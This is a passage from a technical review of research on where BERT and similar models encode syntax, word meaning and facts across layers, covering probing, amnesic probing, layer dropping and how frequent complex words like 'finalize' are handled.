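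Fayyaz and colleagues therefore probed each layer separately and measured how much its vectors help to compress the labels. With N examples and K possible labels, encoding the labels without a probe takes N · log₂K bits. They trained a probe on growing portions of the data and counted the bits needed to encode the labels of each new portion using the probe's predictions. Compression is N · log₂K divided by the total number of bits needed with the probe. For 1,000 examples with two possible labels, a total of 250 bits would give a compression of 4. A layer scores well if the probe predicts the labels well and needs few examples to learn to do so.

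The table shows BERT Base's scores. Scores are comparable across a row but not down a column, since the tasks differ in difficulty.

| Task | Layer 0 | Layer 3 | Layer 6 | Layer 9 | Layer 12 | Best layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic roles | 7.93 | 11.38 | 13.73 | 13.27 | 11.46 | 7 |
| Dependencies | 5.99 | 10.75 | 14.45 | 14.34 | 11.06 | 8 |
| Named entities | 8.37 | 12.95 | 15.50 | 16.87 | 15.64 | 9 |
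| Coreference | 2.74 | 3.29 | 3.95 | 4.58 | 4.09 | 9 |

In these results, scores on one semantic task, semantic roles, peak at a lower layer than scores on a syntactic task. Scores on all four tasks peak between layers 7 and 9, then fall toward the top. The results support a rise in scores from the bottom to the upper-middle layers, but give little reason to divide the layers into a syntactic zone and a semantic one.

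In XLNet, both named entities and semantic roles peaked at layer 4. Fayyaz and colleagues conclude that XLNet concentrates linguistic information in earlier layers than BERT does, and that ELECTRA, which learned to detect replaced words, concentrates it in later ones. ELECTRA peaked one layer later than BERT for coreference, at layer 10, but three layers earlier for entities, at layer 6.

They suggest that the top layers of BERT and XLNet have to return to information about specific words because predicting those words is a surface task, while spotting a replaced word requires more context. The word-sense results complicate this explanation, because DeBERTa-v3 also learned to spot replaced words but distinguishes senses best at lower layers than BERT does. The upper-layer finding reflects BERT's particular training and design at least as much as it reflects semantics.

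*Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?* (Niu, Lu and Penn, 2022) re-examines both 2019 studies and finds no conclusive evidence that BERT separates surface, syntactic and semantic information by layer. It also introduces a probe that accounts for a token's position in the sentence, and argues that depth alone does not explain well how BERT organizes linguistic information. The overlapping peaks in Jawahar and colleagues' results support at least the finding about layer separation.

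### Reading BERT's guesses without a probe

A trained probe may itself learn part of the task. Aoyama and Schneider (2022), in *Probe-Less Probing of BERT's Layer-Wise Linguistic Knowledge with Masked Word Prediction*, avoided this by using BERT's own prediction step, which normally takes the output of layer 12. They masked one token at a time in English web reviews totaling 55,590 tokens, fed the masked token's hidden state from each layer directly into that step, and checked whether the top guess was the original word or at least had the same part of speech.

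With Tenney and colleagues' formula, the expected layer was 3.68 for the right part of speech and 5.22 for the exact word. Gains spread evenly over 12 layers would give 6.5, so even the exact word tends to emerge slightly below the middle. In one review, BERT had to predict the missing word "garage" in "they fixed my garage doors". At layer 3, its top guesses included "own", "new" and "prison". By layer 12, they were "car", "garage" and "front".

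The kind of word made a larger difference than the choice between the two measures. The expected layer for the exact word was 3.11 for determiners such as "the" and 8.05 for proper nouns. For the part of speech alone, it was 6.68 for proper nouns. Aoyama and Schneider suggest that BERT needs more layers when there are more words to choose from. Pronouns don't fit this explanation well, because they are a small class but have an expected layer of 6.76 for the exact word.

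They treat the two measures as rough equivalents of syntax and semantics and see their results as support for the earlier studies. But the experiment has a basic limitation as a test of general word meaning. The blank hides the word, so BERT has to infer it from the sentence. A late correct guess for "garage" is therefore little evidence of how early BERT encodes the meaning of "garage" when the word is visible. Aoyama and Schneider also point out that BERT never learned to make predictions from its lower layers. A wrong guess there may mean only that the hidden state isn't yet in the form the prediction step needs.

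### What remains of the summary for single words

For single words, the part of the summary about surface features is the most accurate, if "surface" includes a word's identity. The claim that syntax is in the middle layers reasonably describes some relations between words, but not English inflection, which probes can detect in almost any layer. The claim that semantics is at the top holds for single words mainly when "semantics" refers to meaning in context, as in the tests of word senses.

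Entity labeling involves both general meaning and context, and it improves over most of BERT's depth. Tenney and colleagues found that layer 1 was enough for many examples but that others needed much higher layers. In Fayyaz and colleagues' scores, about 81% of the rise from layer 0 to the peak occurs by layer 5.

One of Tenney and colleagues' examples shows how the two kinds of meaning can follow each other. In "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", the probes for BERT Base first labeled "toronto" as a place, its usual meaning. According to Tenney and colleagues' conference poster, the probes had identified Toronto as the one being "smoked" by layer 2 or 3, and the label changed from place to organization, meaning the sports team, between layers 3 and 7. The researchers looked for ambiguous sentences, so the example can't show how often this happens. But in a case like this, a test of the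 final label would favor higher layers, even though the name's usual meaning was readable from the start.

Neither of the 2019 studies compared the general meanings of words, so their results don't conflict with the finding that such comparisons work best in the lower layers.

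## What happens when information or whole layers are removed?

Most of the tests so far read BERT's hidden states and leave the model unchanged. A removal test alters the model and checks whether its behavior gets worse, which can show whether BERT uses the information that a probe can read. Lasri and colleagues removed information about whether words are singular or plural. Other researchers have removed information about parts of speech, whole layers, and single units of the feed-forward step.

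### How amnesic probing works

*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) tested whether BERT Base uses six properties when it predicts words: coarse part of speech (12 labels, such as noun and verb), fine part of speech (45 labels), grammatical dependencies, named entities, phrase starts, and phrase ends.

Lasri and colleagues later used this method for grammatical number. A researcher trains a linear classifier to predict the property from one layer's hidden states, removes the part of each hidden state that the classifier relies on, and repeats this until a new classifier does barely better than always guessing the most common label.

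This algorithm is called iterative nullspace projection (INLP). Each round removes one direction per label from the space of hidden states. Removing coarse part-of-speech information at the top layer took 22 rounds and 264 directions. Removing dependency information, which has 41 labels, took 738 directions in a 768-dimensional space.

The altered hidden states then go through any remaining layers and into BERT's prediction step. The result is the share of words that BERT still predicts correctly.

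Removing hundreds of directions may do damage regardless of what they encode, so Elazar and colleagues also removed the same number of random directions. Only damage beyond what the random removal causes counts as evidence that BERT uses the property. The general damage can be large. In *Probing via Prompting*, randomly removing 96 of the 144 attention heads in GPT-2, a text-generating model, raised its prediction loss by 3.52. Removing the 96 heads most important for a given property raised it by only 0.10 to 0.70 more.

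As a further control, Elazar and colleagues restored the correct label by attaching a short vector for it to each altered hidden state, then retrained the prediction step. If accuracy recovers, the missing label can explain the earlier drop.

### What the top layer needs

The table shows the results of removing each property from layer 12's output. Before any removal, BERT's accuracy is 94% when its input contains the word it has to predict (visible words) and 57% or 58% when a blank replaces that word (hidden words). The probe scores are for visible words.

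| Property | Probe accuracy | Visible, property removed | Visible, random removal | Hidden, property removed | Hidden, random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependencies | 76.0 | 7.1 | 12.3 | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| Fine part of speech | 89.5 | 12.3 | 56.5 | 6.0 | 24.7 |
| Coarse part of speech | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 | 33.3 | 54.6 |
| Named entities | 93.5 | 83.1 | 92.6 | 48.4 | 56.9 |
| Phrase start | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 | 56.9 | 57.5 |
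| Phrase end | 83.1 | 94.3 | 93.9 | 56.2 | 57.3 |

A probe can easily detect phrase boundaries at the top layer, but BERT predicts visible words slightly better when this information is removed. Across the six properties, Elazar and colleagues found no correlation between a probe's accuracy on a property and how much removing that property harms BERT's predictions. High probe accuracy is therefore a poor guide to what information BERT uses, at least at this layer.

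"Amnesic Probing" concluded that dependencies, parts of speech and named entities all matter for word prediction. The evidence for dependencies is weak, however. Removing dependency information lowers accuracy on visible words by 87 points, but removing random directions lowers it nearly as much. When the words are hidden, the two removals lower accuracy equally.

The effect also depends on the kind of word. After Elazar and colleagues removed coarse part of speech, accuracy on hidden conjunctions fell from 78% to 4%, and on determiners such as "the" from 82% to 17%. For nouns it fell only from 43% to 34%, and random removal alone lowered it to 39%. Without part-of-speech information, BERT tended to replace function words with content words, for example "and" with "rotate". To predict nouns, BERT evidently relies mostly on something other than the fact that a noun belongs there. This could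 include the meanings of the surrounding words, but the experiment did not test that.

### Removing part of speech at each layer

Elazar and colleagues then removed properties from lower layers and ran the rest of the model on the altered hidden states. A probe can predict coarse part of speech from visible words with more than 80% accuracy at every layer, but removing part-of-speech information did the most damage at layer 11, where word prediction fell 41 points below the random control. The loss from removing named-entity information was also largest at layer 11, at 31 points.

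The pattern was different when words were hidden. Removing coarse part of speech did the most damage around layer 3 and at layer 12, although probes read it accurately only in the upper layers. Named entities mattered most at layer 4, and phrase boundaries at layers 5 to 7.

Elazar and colleagues take these results to show which layers are responsible for processing a property. The peak at layer 11 could also occur because later layers can repair damage done at earlier ones. When they removed part-of-speech information from any of the first seven layers, probes on later layers scored only 6 to 13 points below normal, compared with 17 to 46 points after removal from the upper layers. A layer can therefore appear unimportant simply because many layers come after it.

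Repair by later layers can't explain everything, since no layer comes after layer 12 and removal there caused a drop only 28 points larger than the control did. After removal at layer 11, layer 12 may handle the altered input badly and add to the damage.

The repair is relevant to where BERT stores knowledge about words. INLP removes only what a linear classifier can find, so some information about part of speech may remain in a more complicated form. A visible word's hidden state may also still identify the word. If a later layer can derive from the identity of "table" that it is usually a noun, that layer's weights contain some knowledge about "table", whatever the lower layers store. A blank doesn't identify the word it replaces, which may be why later layers repaired so little after removal from layer 2 when words were hidden. Probes on those layers scored only 33% to 42%, compared with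 32% for always guessing the most common label.

The same problem would affect a removal test of word meaning. If a researcher erased some aspect of meaning at layer 3 and BERT's predictions barely changed, layer 3 might still have contributed it, because later layers could have restored it.

### The 2025 re-examination

The large losses from random removal suggest that INLP destroys a good deal of information besides its target. In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated the tests of dependencies and parts of speech with two more precise methods.

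Mean projection removes one direction per label, which it finds without training a classifier. It takes the average hidden state of the words with that label and subtracts the average hidden state of all other words. The difference is the direction to remove, so the method needs no further rounds.

To see the advantage of mean projection, suppose each hidden state has only two numbers, and nouns average (3, 1) while all other words average (1, 1). The difference is (2, 0), so mean projection sets the first number to zero and leaves the second unchanged. A trained classifier might find a slightly tilted direction, such as (2, 1). Removing that direction changes both numbers and still leaves a difference between the two averages. A second round would remove the difference, but it would also remove all the other information in the hidden states.

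LEACE, the other method, also makes a single targeted change and is proven to remove all linear information about the property. It takes more computation than mean projection. Neither method removes information that only a nonlinear probe could find.

The next table shows BERT's accuracy on visible words after each kind of removal from the top layer, with the matching random control in parentheses. Accuracy before removal was 94.1%.

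| Method | Dependencies | Fine part of speech | Coarse part of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP, repeated in 2025 | 8.7 (4.7) | 14.6 (4.9) | 73.0 (90.2) |
| Mean projection | 79.5 (94.0) | 65.4 (93.9) | 86.9 (94.1) |
| LEACE | 86.8 (93.7) | 71.0 (94.0) | 90.2 (94.0) |

In the repeated INLP test, removing random directions did more damage than removing the targeted ones for dependencies and fine part of speech, so the test gave no evidence that BERT uses either property. With mean projection and LEACE, the random control had almost no effect, while removing the property lowered accuracy in all three cases. Giving the correct labels back restored accuracy to about 97%.

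The re-examination supports the conclusion that BERT uses these properties and strengthens the evidence for dependencies, but it finds much smaller effects. The loss from removing dependencies shrinks from 87 points to 15 with mean projection and 7 with LEACE. For coarse part of speech, it shrinks from 32 points to 7 and 4, respectively. Most of the original losses came from collateral damage. The losses from mean projection may also include some, since LEACE changes the hidden states less and has a smaller effect on predictions.

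Dobrzeniecka and colleagues also broke the results down by word class. Mean projection and LEACE still made BERT much worse at determiners and conjunctions. Accuracy on verbs did not change, while accuracy on nouns fell 5 points with mean projection and rose 1 point with LEACE. Judging from the percentages, the samples seem to have been small, perhaps with only five conjunctions, but the results strengthen the earlier finding that part of speech matters mainly for function words.

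Their comparisons cover only the top layer, so the peak at layer 11 still depends on INLP. The number of directions INLP removes can differ from layer to layer, and so can the amount of other information lost with them, which makes the shape of that curve uncertain. They also could not recheck the original study's results for named entities and phrase boundaries because they could not obtain the data.

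Removing a property more completely tends to damage more of the other information. More precise removal reduces this trade-off but doesn't eliminate it. Davies, Jiang and Zhai (2023) report in *Competence-Based Analysis of Language Models* that the trade-off appeared in every method examined in follow-up work.

### Dropping whole layers

Removing a layer eliminates its weights and its contribution to the hidden states, so it might seem a more direct test of what the layer stores. In *On the Effect of Dropping Layers of Pre-trained Transformer Models*, Sajjad, Dalvi and colleagues (2020) removed two, four or six of BERT Base's 12 layers, then trained the smaller model further on standard language tasks, such as judging a review's sentiment or whether one sentence follows from another.

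BERT did surprisingly well without its upper half. Removing layers 7 to 12 lowered its scores by an average of 2.91 points. Its score fell from 88.79 to 88.45 on a test of how similar two sentences are in meaning, and from 84.04 to 81.13 on a test of whether one sentence follows from another. Removing layers from the bottom did the most harm in all the models tested.

This fits the idea that the lower layers supply something essential, and Sajjad and colleagues mention word meaning as one possibility. But removing the top layers and removing the bottom layers aren't equivalent tests. The new task-specific step is trained on the output of layer 6 when the top six layers are removed, whereas removing the bottom six gives layer 7 vectors straight from the embedding table, although it was originally trained on the output of layer 6. Some of the harm may come from this mismatch rather than from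 lost knowledge.

A mismatch is not always so damaging. Removing layers 6 and 7 lowered BERT's score by less than one point, and it remained competitive without four middle layers. Sajjad and colleagues also tried removing the layers that least changed the vector of the sentence's opening marker. In BERT, this method first picked layers 3 and 5, and it worked poorly. A layer that barely changes the marker's vector evidently isn't always dispensable, since it may contribute more to the vectors of the other words.

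In *Transformer Layers as Painters*, Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024) extended these tests to the 24-layer BERT Large. Its performance on language tasks declined gradually as they skipped more of the middle layers. Running the middle layers in random order did less damage than skipping them. Replacing them all with copies of the central layer did the most damage of any change tested. The researchers conclude that the middle layers work with hidden states in a common format but perform different functions.

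This tolerance makes it hard to infer what a layer stores from the effect of removing it, because a middle layer may contribute something of its own even though the model performs fairly well without it. The evidence that skipping an early layer is catastrophic comes from the text-generating model Llama 2, not from BERT.

Further training also complicates the results because it lets the remaining layers compensate. Sun and colleagues also tested BERT with its layers fixed, training only a new output step, and some of their rearranged models still matched or exceeded the original. But neither study's tasks tested single words. A model can identify two sentences as similar even if it has lost some information about "finalize".

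Specific knowledge may be harder to replace than general ability. Sun and colleagues describe work on newer language models in which removing layers worsened answers to factual questions, and retraining did not fully restore their quality.

### When facts become readable

Facts are easier to test one at a time than general language ability. *BERTnesia* (Wallat, Singh and Anand, 2021) extends a 2020 study by the same researchers, which used fill-in-the-blank sentences to measure how much factual knowledge can be read at each of BERT Base's layers. One example is "The capital of Germany is ___" ("Berlin"). Others are closer to word meaning, such as "Rocks are ___" ("solid"). Every answer is a single entry in BERT's vocabulary.

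Unlike Aoyama and Schneider, Wallat and colleagues trained a separate copy of BERT's prediction step for each layer, using Wikipedia text and leaving BERT itself unchanged.

The share of correct first guesses rose slowly in the lower layers, then almost exponentially after layer 8. At the top layer, BERT got 29% right in the largest set of factual questions and 15% in the set that includes the question about rocks. For about 15% of the relation types in the factual set, BERT's score roughly doubled at the last layer.

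Layer 12 lost some answers that earlier layers had right. Layer 10 correctly gave "Philadelphia" as the birthplace of the film character Rocky Balboa, but layer 12 ranked it 26th. Layer 12 missed 18% of the questions in the factual set that at least one layer answered correctly, and about a third in the other sets. Some of these misses may be due to luck, because a question has 12 chances to count as correct when an answer from any layer is accepted.

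Wallat and colleagues conclude that BERT stores relational knowledge mainly in its last few layers. But their experiment shows where the answer becomes readable at the blank, which can differ from where the knowledge is stored. To fill in "Berlin", BERT has to combine "capital" and "Germany", bring the result to the blank and put it in a form that the prediction step can use. The weights that link Germany with Berlin could be in a lower layer even if the answer appears only near the top. Wallat and colleagues note that the last layers specialize in predicting blanks, which would favor those layers in this test.

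Vulić and colleagues tested the vectors of visible words in 2020, while Wallat and colleagues, like Aoyama and Schneider, hid the word that BERT had to produce. A test with a hidden word would give its best results in higher layers even if the lower layers contained all the relevant knowledge. The findings therefore differ less from the 2020 word-vector results than they appear to.

### Feed-forward layers as memories

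To find out which weights store a fact, researchers can change the 3,072 internal units of a layer's feed-forward step, often called neurons. Leaving out constant terms, the step computes

FF(h) = Σᵢ f(h · kᵢ) vᵢ

Here h is the incoming hidden state and f is the nonlinear function. Each unit i has a vector of incoming weights, kᵢ, and a vector of outgoing weights, vᵢ. When the hidden state resembles kᵢ, the product h · kᵢ is large and the unit adds a large multiple of vᵢ to the output.

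This resembles a memory lookup. The vector kᵢ acts as a key that matches certain inputs, and vᵢ is the value returned. For example, one unit might respond to text about the capital of Germany and add a vector that makes "Berlin" more likely. Wallat and colleagues credit Geva and colleagues with finding that feed-forward layers work as key–value memories.

Evidence that they do has to come from what the units respond to and what happens when someone changes them. The formula alone doesn't prove it, since it would also describe a network with random weights.

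Dai and colleagues built on this idea to look for individual facts. According to Wallat and colleagues' summary, they used integrated gradients to select the units most responsible for a correct answer. This technique raises a unit's activity from zero to its normal level in small steps and adds up the effect on the prediction. It selected about six units per fact on average; BERT Base has 36,864 feed-forward units. Suppressing the selected units made the model significantly worse at giving that fact.

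This is better evidence about storage than a probe's score, because it connects a fact to particular weights and to the model's answers. But a unit that affects an answer may help to recognize the question or carry the answer to the blank, rather than store the fact.

It is also easier to check whether BERT has lost a fact such as Germany's capital than whether it has lost the meaning of a verb, because the fact has one correct answer. No single fill-in-the-blank sentence tests whether BERT knows what "finalize" means. A researcher would need several, covering for instance what people finalize, which verbs could replace "finalize" and what state results.

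### Experiments on word meaning itself

Davies and colleagues came closer to testing what happens when word meaning is removed. They studied 14 relations in BERT Base, including what kind of thing something is, what it is part of and what people use it for. The sentences came from the same collection as "Rocks are ___". For example, BERT should complete "A laser is a ___ which creates coherent light" with "device".

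For each relation, they trained a neural network probe on pairs of hidden states from the top layer. One came from the blank and the other from a word in the same position. The probe had to tell whether that word was the correct answer or the answer to a different sentence. They then changed the blank's hidden state so that the probe would no longer detect the relation:

h′ = h + ε · sign(g)

The vector g gives the direction each number has to move to change the probe's prediction. The sign function keeps only the plus or minus, so every number moves by the same small amount, ε = 0.1. Unlike projection, this method can also target information that a linear probe would miss.

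If BERT relies on the right relation, its prediction for "laser" should change when Davies and colleagues attack the "kind of thing" relation and stay the same when they attack any of the other 13. They combined both requirements into one score from 0 to 1, on which BERT averaged .381 and RoBERTa .334. A model whose predictions changed after every attack would score 1/14, or about .07, so Davies and colleagues conclude that both models partly distinguish the relevant relation from the others.

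That baseline is easy to beat because the 13 irrelevant relations make up 13/14 of the score. A model whose guesses never changed would score about .93 without using the relevant relation. BERT's score of .381 implies that it kept only 33% to 41% of its top guesses when the attack targeted an irrelevant relation. Either the attacks damaged much more than their target, or the relations overlap heavily in BERT's hidden states. The average score can't show whether attacking the relevant relation had a different effect from attacking an irrelevant one.

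The experiment doesn't provide evidence about the lower layers either. Davies and colleagues changed only the top layer's output so that no later layer could repair it. This solves the problem that complicated Elazar and colleagues' results, but it means the test can't compare layers.

*Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (2026) examines synonyms, opposites and category relations by switching internal features on and off. Of the models tested, only Llama 3.1 showed strong effects, which were largest for opposites and generally weakest for synonyms. The effects were on a probe's predictions, so this evidence has the same weakness as Li and Subramani's attempt to change inflection.

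The other properties in these experiments are mostly grammatical or factual. *Naturalistic Causal Probing for Morpho-Syntax* (2022), which tests BERT with altered versions of sentences, also concerns grammatical gender and number. The claim that BERT's lower layers store the meanings of frequent complex words therefore has no direct support from removal experiments. The harm from dropping the bottom layers fits this claim, but it also fits the simpler explanation that the upper layers can't work with unprocessed input.

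A direct test would alter the weights of the lower layers and measure the effect on a particular word. For "finalize", a researcher could look for feed-forward units in layers 1 to 4 whose suppression makes BERT worse at predicting the verb's typical objects or its synonyms. Suppressing them should not affect how BERT handles "final" and "tribalize", since otherwise it may only have damaged BERT's handling of one of the word's parts or its general ability to combine them. Suppressing the same number of random units would serve as a control. The researcher would also have to repeat the test in higher layers, because finding such units in the lower layers would not show that BERT keeps most of the word's meaning there.

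## Are the meanings of frequent complex words stored or computed?

Psycholinguists, who study how people process language, have long debated whether readers recall a word like "finalize" whole or work out its meaning from "final" and "-ize". The claim that BERT stores the meaning of "finalize" comes from an argument that Hofmann and colleagues adapted from this field.

### Storage and computation in people

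On a pure storage account, the mental lexicon (a person's memory for words) has an entry for every familiar complex word. On a pure computation account, it has entries only for stems and affixes, which readers combine each time they see the word. Dual-route models allow both storage and computation. In a parallel model, both routes start at once and compete. In a serial model, readers look for a stored entry first and compute the meaning only if they find none.

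Much of the evidence comes from lexical decision, a task in which people see a string of letters and decide as fast as they can whether it is a word. They respond faster to common words. Their speed on "walked" should therefore depend on how often "walked" itself occurs if they store it whole, and on how often they meet "walk" in any form if they take it apart.

Burani, Salmaso and Caramazza, in *Morphological Structures and Lexical Access*, found that both frequencies affected decision times for Italian words such as "sentito" ("heard"), a form of "sentire". Caramazza, Laudanna and Romani (1988), in *Lexical access and inflectional morphology*, tested invented words. People had the most trouble with those made entirely of real morphemes (meaningful parts), like "teached" in English. If readers only looked up whole words, the parts should make no difference, because no invented word has an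 entry.

Caramazza and colleagues explain this with a model in which a letter string activates both whole-word units and morpheme units. The whole-word units respond faster to known words, so the morpheme units matter mainly for new ones. The two routes start in parallel, but the outcome is much the same as in a serial model.

In *Frequency Effects and the Representational Status of Regular Inflections*, Alegre and Gordon (1999) ask whether people decompose inflected words, access them whole, or do both, with the two processes competing. In a companion paper, *Is There a Dual System for Regular Inflections?*, Gordon and Alegre (1999) describe four lexical decision experiments that varied the frequency of the inflected form while holding the frequency of its stem's word family constant. The form's own frequency had an effect only above about 6 occurrences per million words, whereas for simple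 words it had an effect at every frequency. People therefore seem to store even regular forms if they encounter them often enough.

### The argument about BERT

In *Superbizarre Is Not Superb* (2021), Hofmann and colleagues describe BERT as a serial dual-route model. Four verbs illustrate the reasoning.

| Verb | BERT's subwords | Occurrences in English Wikipedia | Proposed source of the meaning |
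|---|---|---|---|
| stabilize | stabilize | – | Stored with its vocabulary entry |
| finalize | final, ##ize | 2,540 | Could be stored in the weights |
| mobilize | mob, ##ili, ##ze | 6,904 | Could be stored in the weights |
| tribalize | tribal, ##ize | 0 | Computed from the subwords |

"Stabilize" has its own embedding, and BERT never receives "stable" separately when it reads the word. BERT has no occurrences of "tribalize" to learn from, so it can only combine the word's two subwords. This works if the subwords are meaningful, but most of those in "templatize" are not. Hofmann and colleagues conclude that BERT should interpret new words best when its input consists of real stems and affixes.

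A serial model fits the tokenizer well, since the tokenizer checks for a whole-word entry before it splits anything, but it fits the layers less well. Once "finalize" and "tribalize" have each been split into two subwords, they go through the same 12 layers with the same weights. BERT has no separate step that searches for a stored meaning and computes one only if the search fails. Any difference between the two words has to come from how those weights process them.

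BERT plausibly learned something specific about "finalize". BERT's training picks 15% of subwords for prediction, so the chance of picking at least one of two subwords is 1 − .85², or about 28%. In a single pass through Wikipedia, BERT would therefore have to predict "final", "##ize" or both in about 700 occurrences of "finalize". Devlin and colleagues report about 40 passes over the training text. Each such prediction could strengthen the link between the two subwords and the contexts where they occur together.

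It is less clear whether this is enough for BERT to store a meaning. Wikipedia made up about 2.5 billion words of BERT's training text, which puts "finalize" at about 1.0 occurrence per million words and "mobilize" at 2.8. Both are below the threshold that Gordon and Alegre found for people. The comparison is loose, because their threshold applies to inflected forms and BERT saw its text many times. Still, it shows that a raw count in the thousands doesn't establish that a word is frequent enough to store, which would take evidence specific to BERT.

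### The DelBERT experiment

To test their hypothesis about meaningful parts, Hofmann and colleagues compared ordinary BERT with DelBERT (Derivation leveraging BERT). Both have the same pretrained weights, but DelBERT receives complex words split into stems and affixes. In the standard example, taken from the paper's title, BERT's tokenizer makes "superb" the first piece of "superbizarre", so a negative word looks positive, whereas DelBERT receives "super" and "bizarre".

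Both models classified complex words presented without a sentence. Each word's label reflected the kinds of text it occurs in, such as positive or negative product reviews. Hofmann and colleagues trained each model 20 times with different random seeds, and the table shows the average F1 scores on the test words.

| Source of the words | Classes | BERT | DelBERT | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
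| Amazon reviews | Positive or negative | .624 | .639 | .015 |
| arXiv papers | Physics or computer science | .700 | .723 | .023 |
| Reddit posts | Entertainment or discussion | .664 | .701 | .037 |

DelBERT did better on all three datasets, so how a word is split clearly affects what BERT can do with it. The differences are small, though, and neither model is very accurate. One reason may be that the labels are only loosely related to meaning, since a word can appear mainly in negative reviews without being negative itself.

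The evidence for storage comes from Hofmann and colleagues' further analysis, which divided the words into low, middle and high frequency. DelBERT's advantage came from the less frequent words, while on the most frequent ones BERT did about as well despite its worse segmentation. The dual-route account predicts this, because if BERT has already stored the meaning of "mobilize", splitting the word into "mob", "##ili" and "##ze" does little harm.

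The experiment can't show which layers would hold such knowledge. Hofmann and colleagues fine-tuned both models, adjusting all of BERT's weights for the classification task, and measured only the final predictions. Even if storage fully explains the result for frequent words, the knowledge could be in layer 2, in layer 10 or spread across all layers.

### Other reasons why BERT might catch up

Storage is one of several explanations for the result on frequent words. The simplest alternative is that the two models sometimes get the same input. BERT's tokenizer splits "finalize" into "final" and "##ize", as a linguist would. DelBERT can't improve on that split, so equal performance on "finalize" wouldn't be evidence of storage. "Mobilize" is a much better test, because BERT's fragments are misleading and a correct split would provide the stem "mobile". If the meanings of frequent words are stored,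 the two models should perform equally even on frequent words that the tokenizer splits badly. Equal averages over all frequent words are weaker evidence.

Frequent complex words are also more likely to have meanings that go beyond their parts. Knowing "real" and "-ize" doesn't tell a reader that "realize" can mean becoming aware of something. Splitting such words correctly is less useful, so DelBERT's advantage should shrink even if BERT has stored nothing about the whole word.

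Fine-tuning may also help BERT make up for bad splits. During fine-tuning, the model can learn how combinations of fragments relate to the labels, and it may reuse what it learns for similar test words. This would reduce the gap between the models even if BERT had not stored any meanings during pretraining. To explain the pattern, fine-tuning would have to help more with frequent words than with rare ones, which is possible but untested.

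BERT may benefit from a stored link between "mob", "##ili" and "##ze" that DelBERT may be unable to use because it receives a different sequence. If the two models score equally, DelBERT's gain from better parts could have offset its loss of stored knowledge, and comparing only the total scores can't separate these effects.

### What DagoBERT shows about rare words

A year earlier, Hofmann, Pierrehumbert and Schütze (2020) tested in *DagoBERT* whether BERT can form derivatives. They left out frequent derivatives, reasoning that these probably appeared many times in BERT's training data and that BERT might have memorized which affix goes with which base. They collected 413,271 derivatives in about 124 million sentences from Reddit, then used only those that occurred fewer than 128 times, such as "antijonny" and "unwashable".

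In the main task, BERT sees a sentence such as "this jacket is unwearable" with an affix masked, and ranks the possible affixes. As in bilingual lexicon induction, the score is one divided by the rank of the right answer, but here it is zero if the right answer ranks below tenth. Hofmann and colleagues averaged the scores for each affix, then averaged those results across affixes.

BERT's vocabulary is poorly suited to prefixed words. After a prefix, the tokenizer needs an entry marked ## for the base, but only 795 of the 20,259 bases in the study have one. It therefore splits "unallowed" into "una", "##llo" and "##wed", although "un" and "allowed" are both in the vocabulary. Putting a hyphen between prefix and base solves this, because BERT then receives "un", "-" and "allowed". Unmodified BERT scored .272 on prefixes with the hyphen, compared with .199 when the input kept the prefix but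 split the base into fragments. Suffixed words have this problem less, since the base comes first and can keep its normal entry, as in "tribal" and "##ize".

The next table shows how frequency affected prefix prediction. DagoBERT is a version of BERT fine-tuned for the task, and the LSTM is an older type of neural network trained for comparison. The same base can occur in both the training and test data with shared bases, but not with separate bases.

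| Model and data | Words found once | Words found 64–127 times |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified BERT, separate bases | .199 | .351 |
| DagoBERT, separate bases | .375 | .417 |
| DagoBERT, shared bases | .373 | .957 |
| LSTM, separate bases | .139 | .115 |
| LSTM, shared bases | .152 | .907 |

The two DagoBERT rows show how much memorization can raise scores. Sharing bases between the training and test sets makes no difference for words found only once, but it raises the score from .417 to .957 for the most frequent words, presumably because the model has seen nearly every test word, or at least its base, during fine-tuning. The LSTM shows the same pattern. So BERT's design, like that of other networks, can store links between bases and affixes given a few dozen examples of each. BERT learns these links during fine-tuning, so they are not evidence of what it stored beforehand.

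The row for unmodified BERT is more relevant to that question. The model's score rises with frequency even though it was not trained on the task. Hofmann and colleagues take this as a sign that derivatives common on Reddit were also more common in BERT's training text. The most frequent group averages only 3.5 occurrences per billion words, which would be about 12 in all of BERT's training data, so some word-specific learning may begin at very low frequencies. However, derivatives may be common because they combine bases and affixes in more typical ways, which would also make them easier to predict without any memory of the word.

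The researchers also tested whether BERT could tell a real prefixed word from the same base with a random affix. They trained a classifier on BERT's output, once with BERT's weights frozen and once with all the weights fine-tuned. Guessing would score .500.

| Input and training | Found once | Found 8–15 times | Found 64–127 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen, stem and affix | .634 | .675 | .698 |
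| Frozen, BERT's own split | .572 | .590 | .608 |
| Frozen, difference | .062 | .085 | .090 |
| Fine-tuned, stem and affix | .762 | .807 | .799 |
| Fine-tuned, BERT's own split | .739 | .769 | .753 |
| Fine-tuned, difference | .023 | .038 | .046 |

The benefit of a correct split tends to grow with frequency here, whereas in the DelBERT experiment it disappears for the most frequent words. The two results may be compatible, because even the last column covers very rare words, and "finalize" is nearly 300 times as common as the average word there. If both results generalize, correct splits help more as words go from extremely rare to rare, and help less once words become common. But the two experiments use different tasks, so they don't establish a single trend across frequencies.

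The same table supports one of the alternatives to storage. Fine-tuning reduces the average benefit of a correct split, across all frequencies, from 7.8 points to 3.5. Evidently it can make up for part of the damage from bad splits, even for words far too rare for BERT to have stored. Because both models in the DelBERT experiment were fine-tuned, a test with frozen weights would have shown more clearly what BERT had learned about frequent words before fine-tuning.

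### Derivation by analogy in larger models

The dual-route account doesn't specify how a model computes the meaning or form of a word it hasn't stored. The model could apply a general rule or compare the new word with similar words it has stored. In *Derivational morphology reveals analogical generalization in large language models*, Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues (2025) tested these possibilities with GPT-J, a text-generating model with about 6 billion weights. They chose it because its training text, the Pile, is public.

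Researchers studied how adjectives become nouns with "-ity" or "-ness". Adjectives ending in "-able" nearly always take "-ity" ("availability"), and those ending in "-ish" take "-ness" ("selfishness"). Adjectives ending in "-ive" or "-ous" vary between the two. These variable adjectives are needed to distinguish rules from analogy, because both predict the same answer for the regular ones.

The researchers fitted two simple models of human word formation to the same text. One learns rules and picks the most reliable rule that applies. The other stores every example and adds up the support for each suffix:

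Support(-ness) = Σⱼ nⱼ · sim(x, wⱼ)

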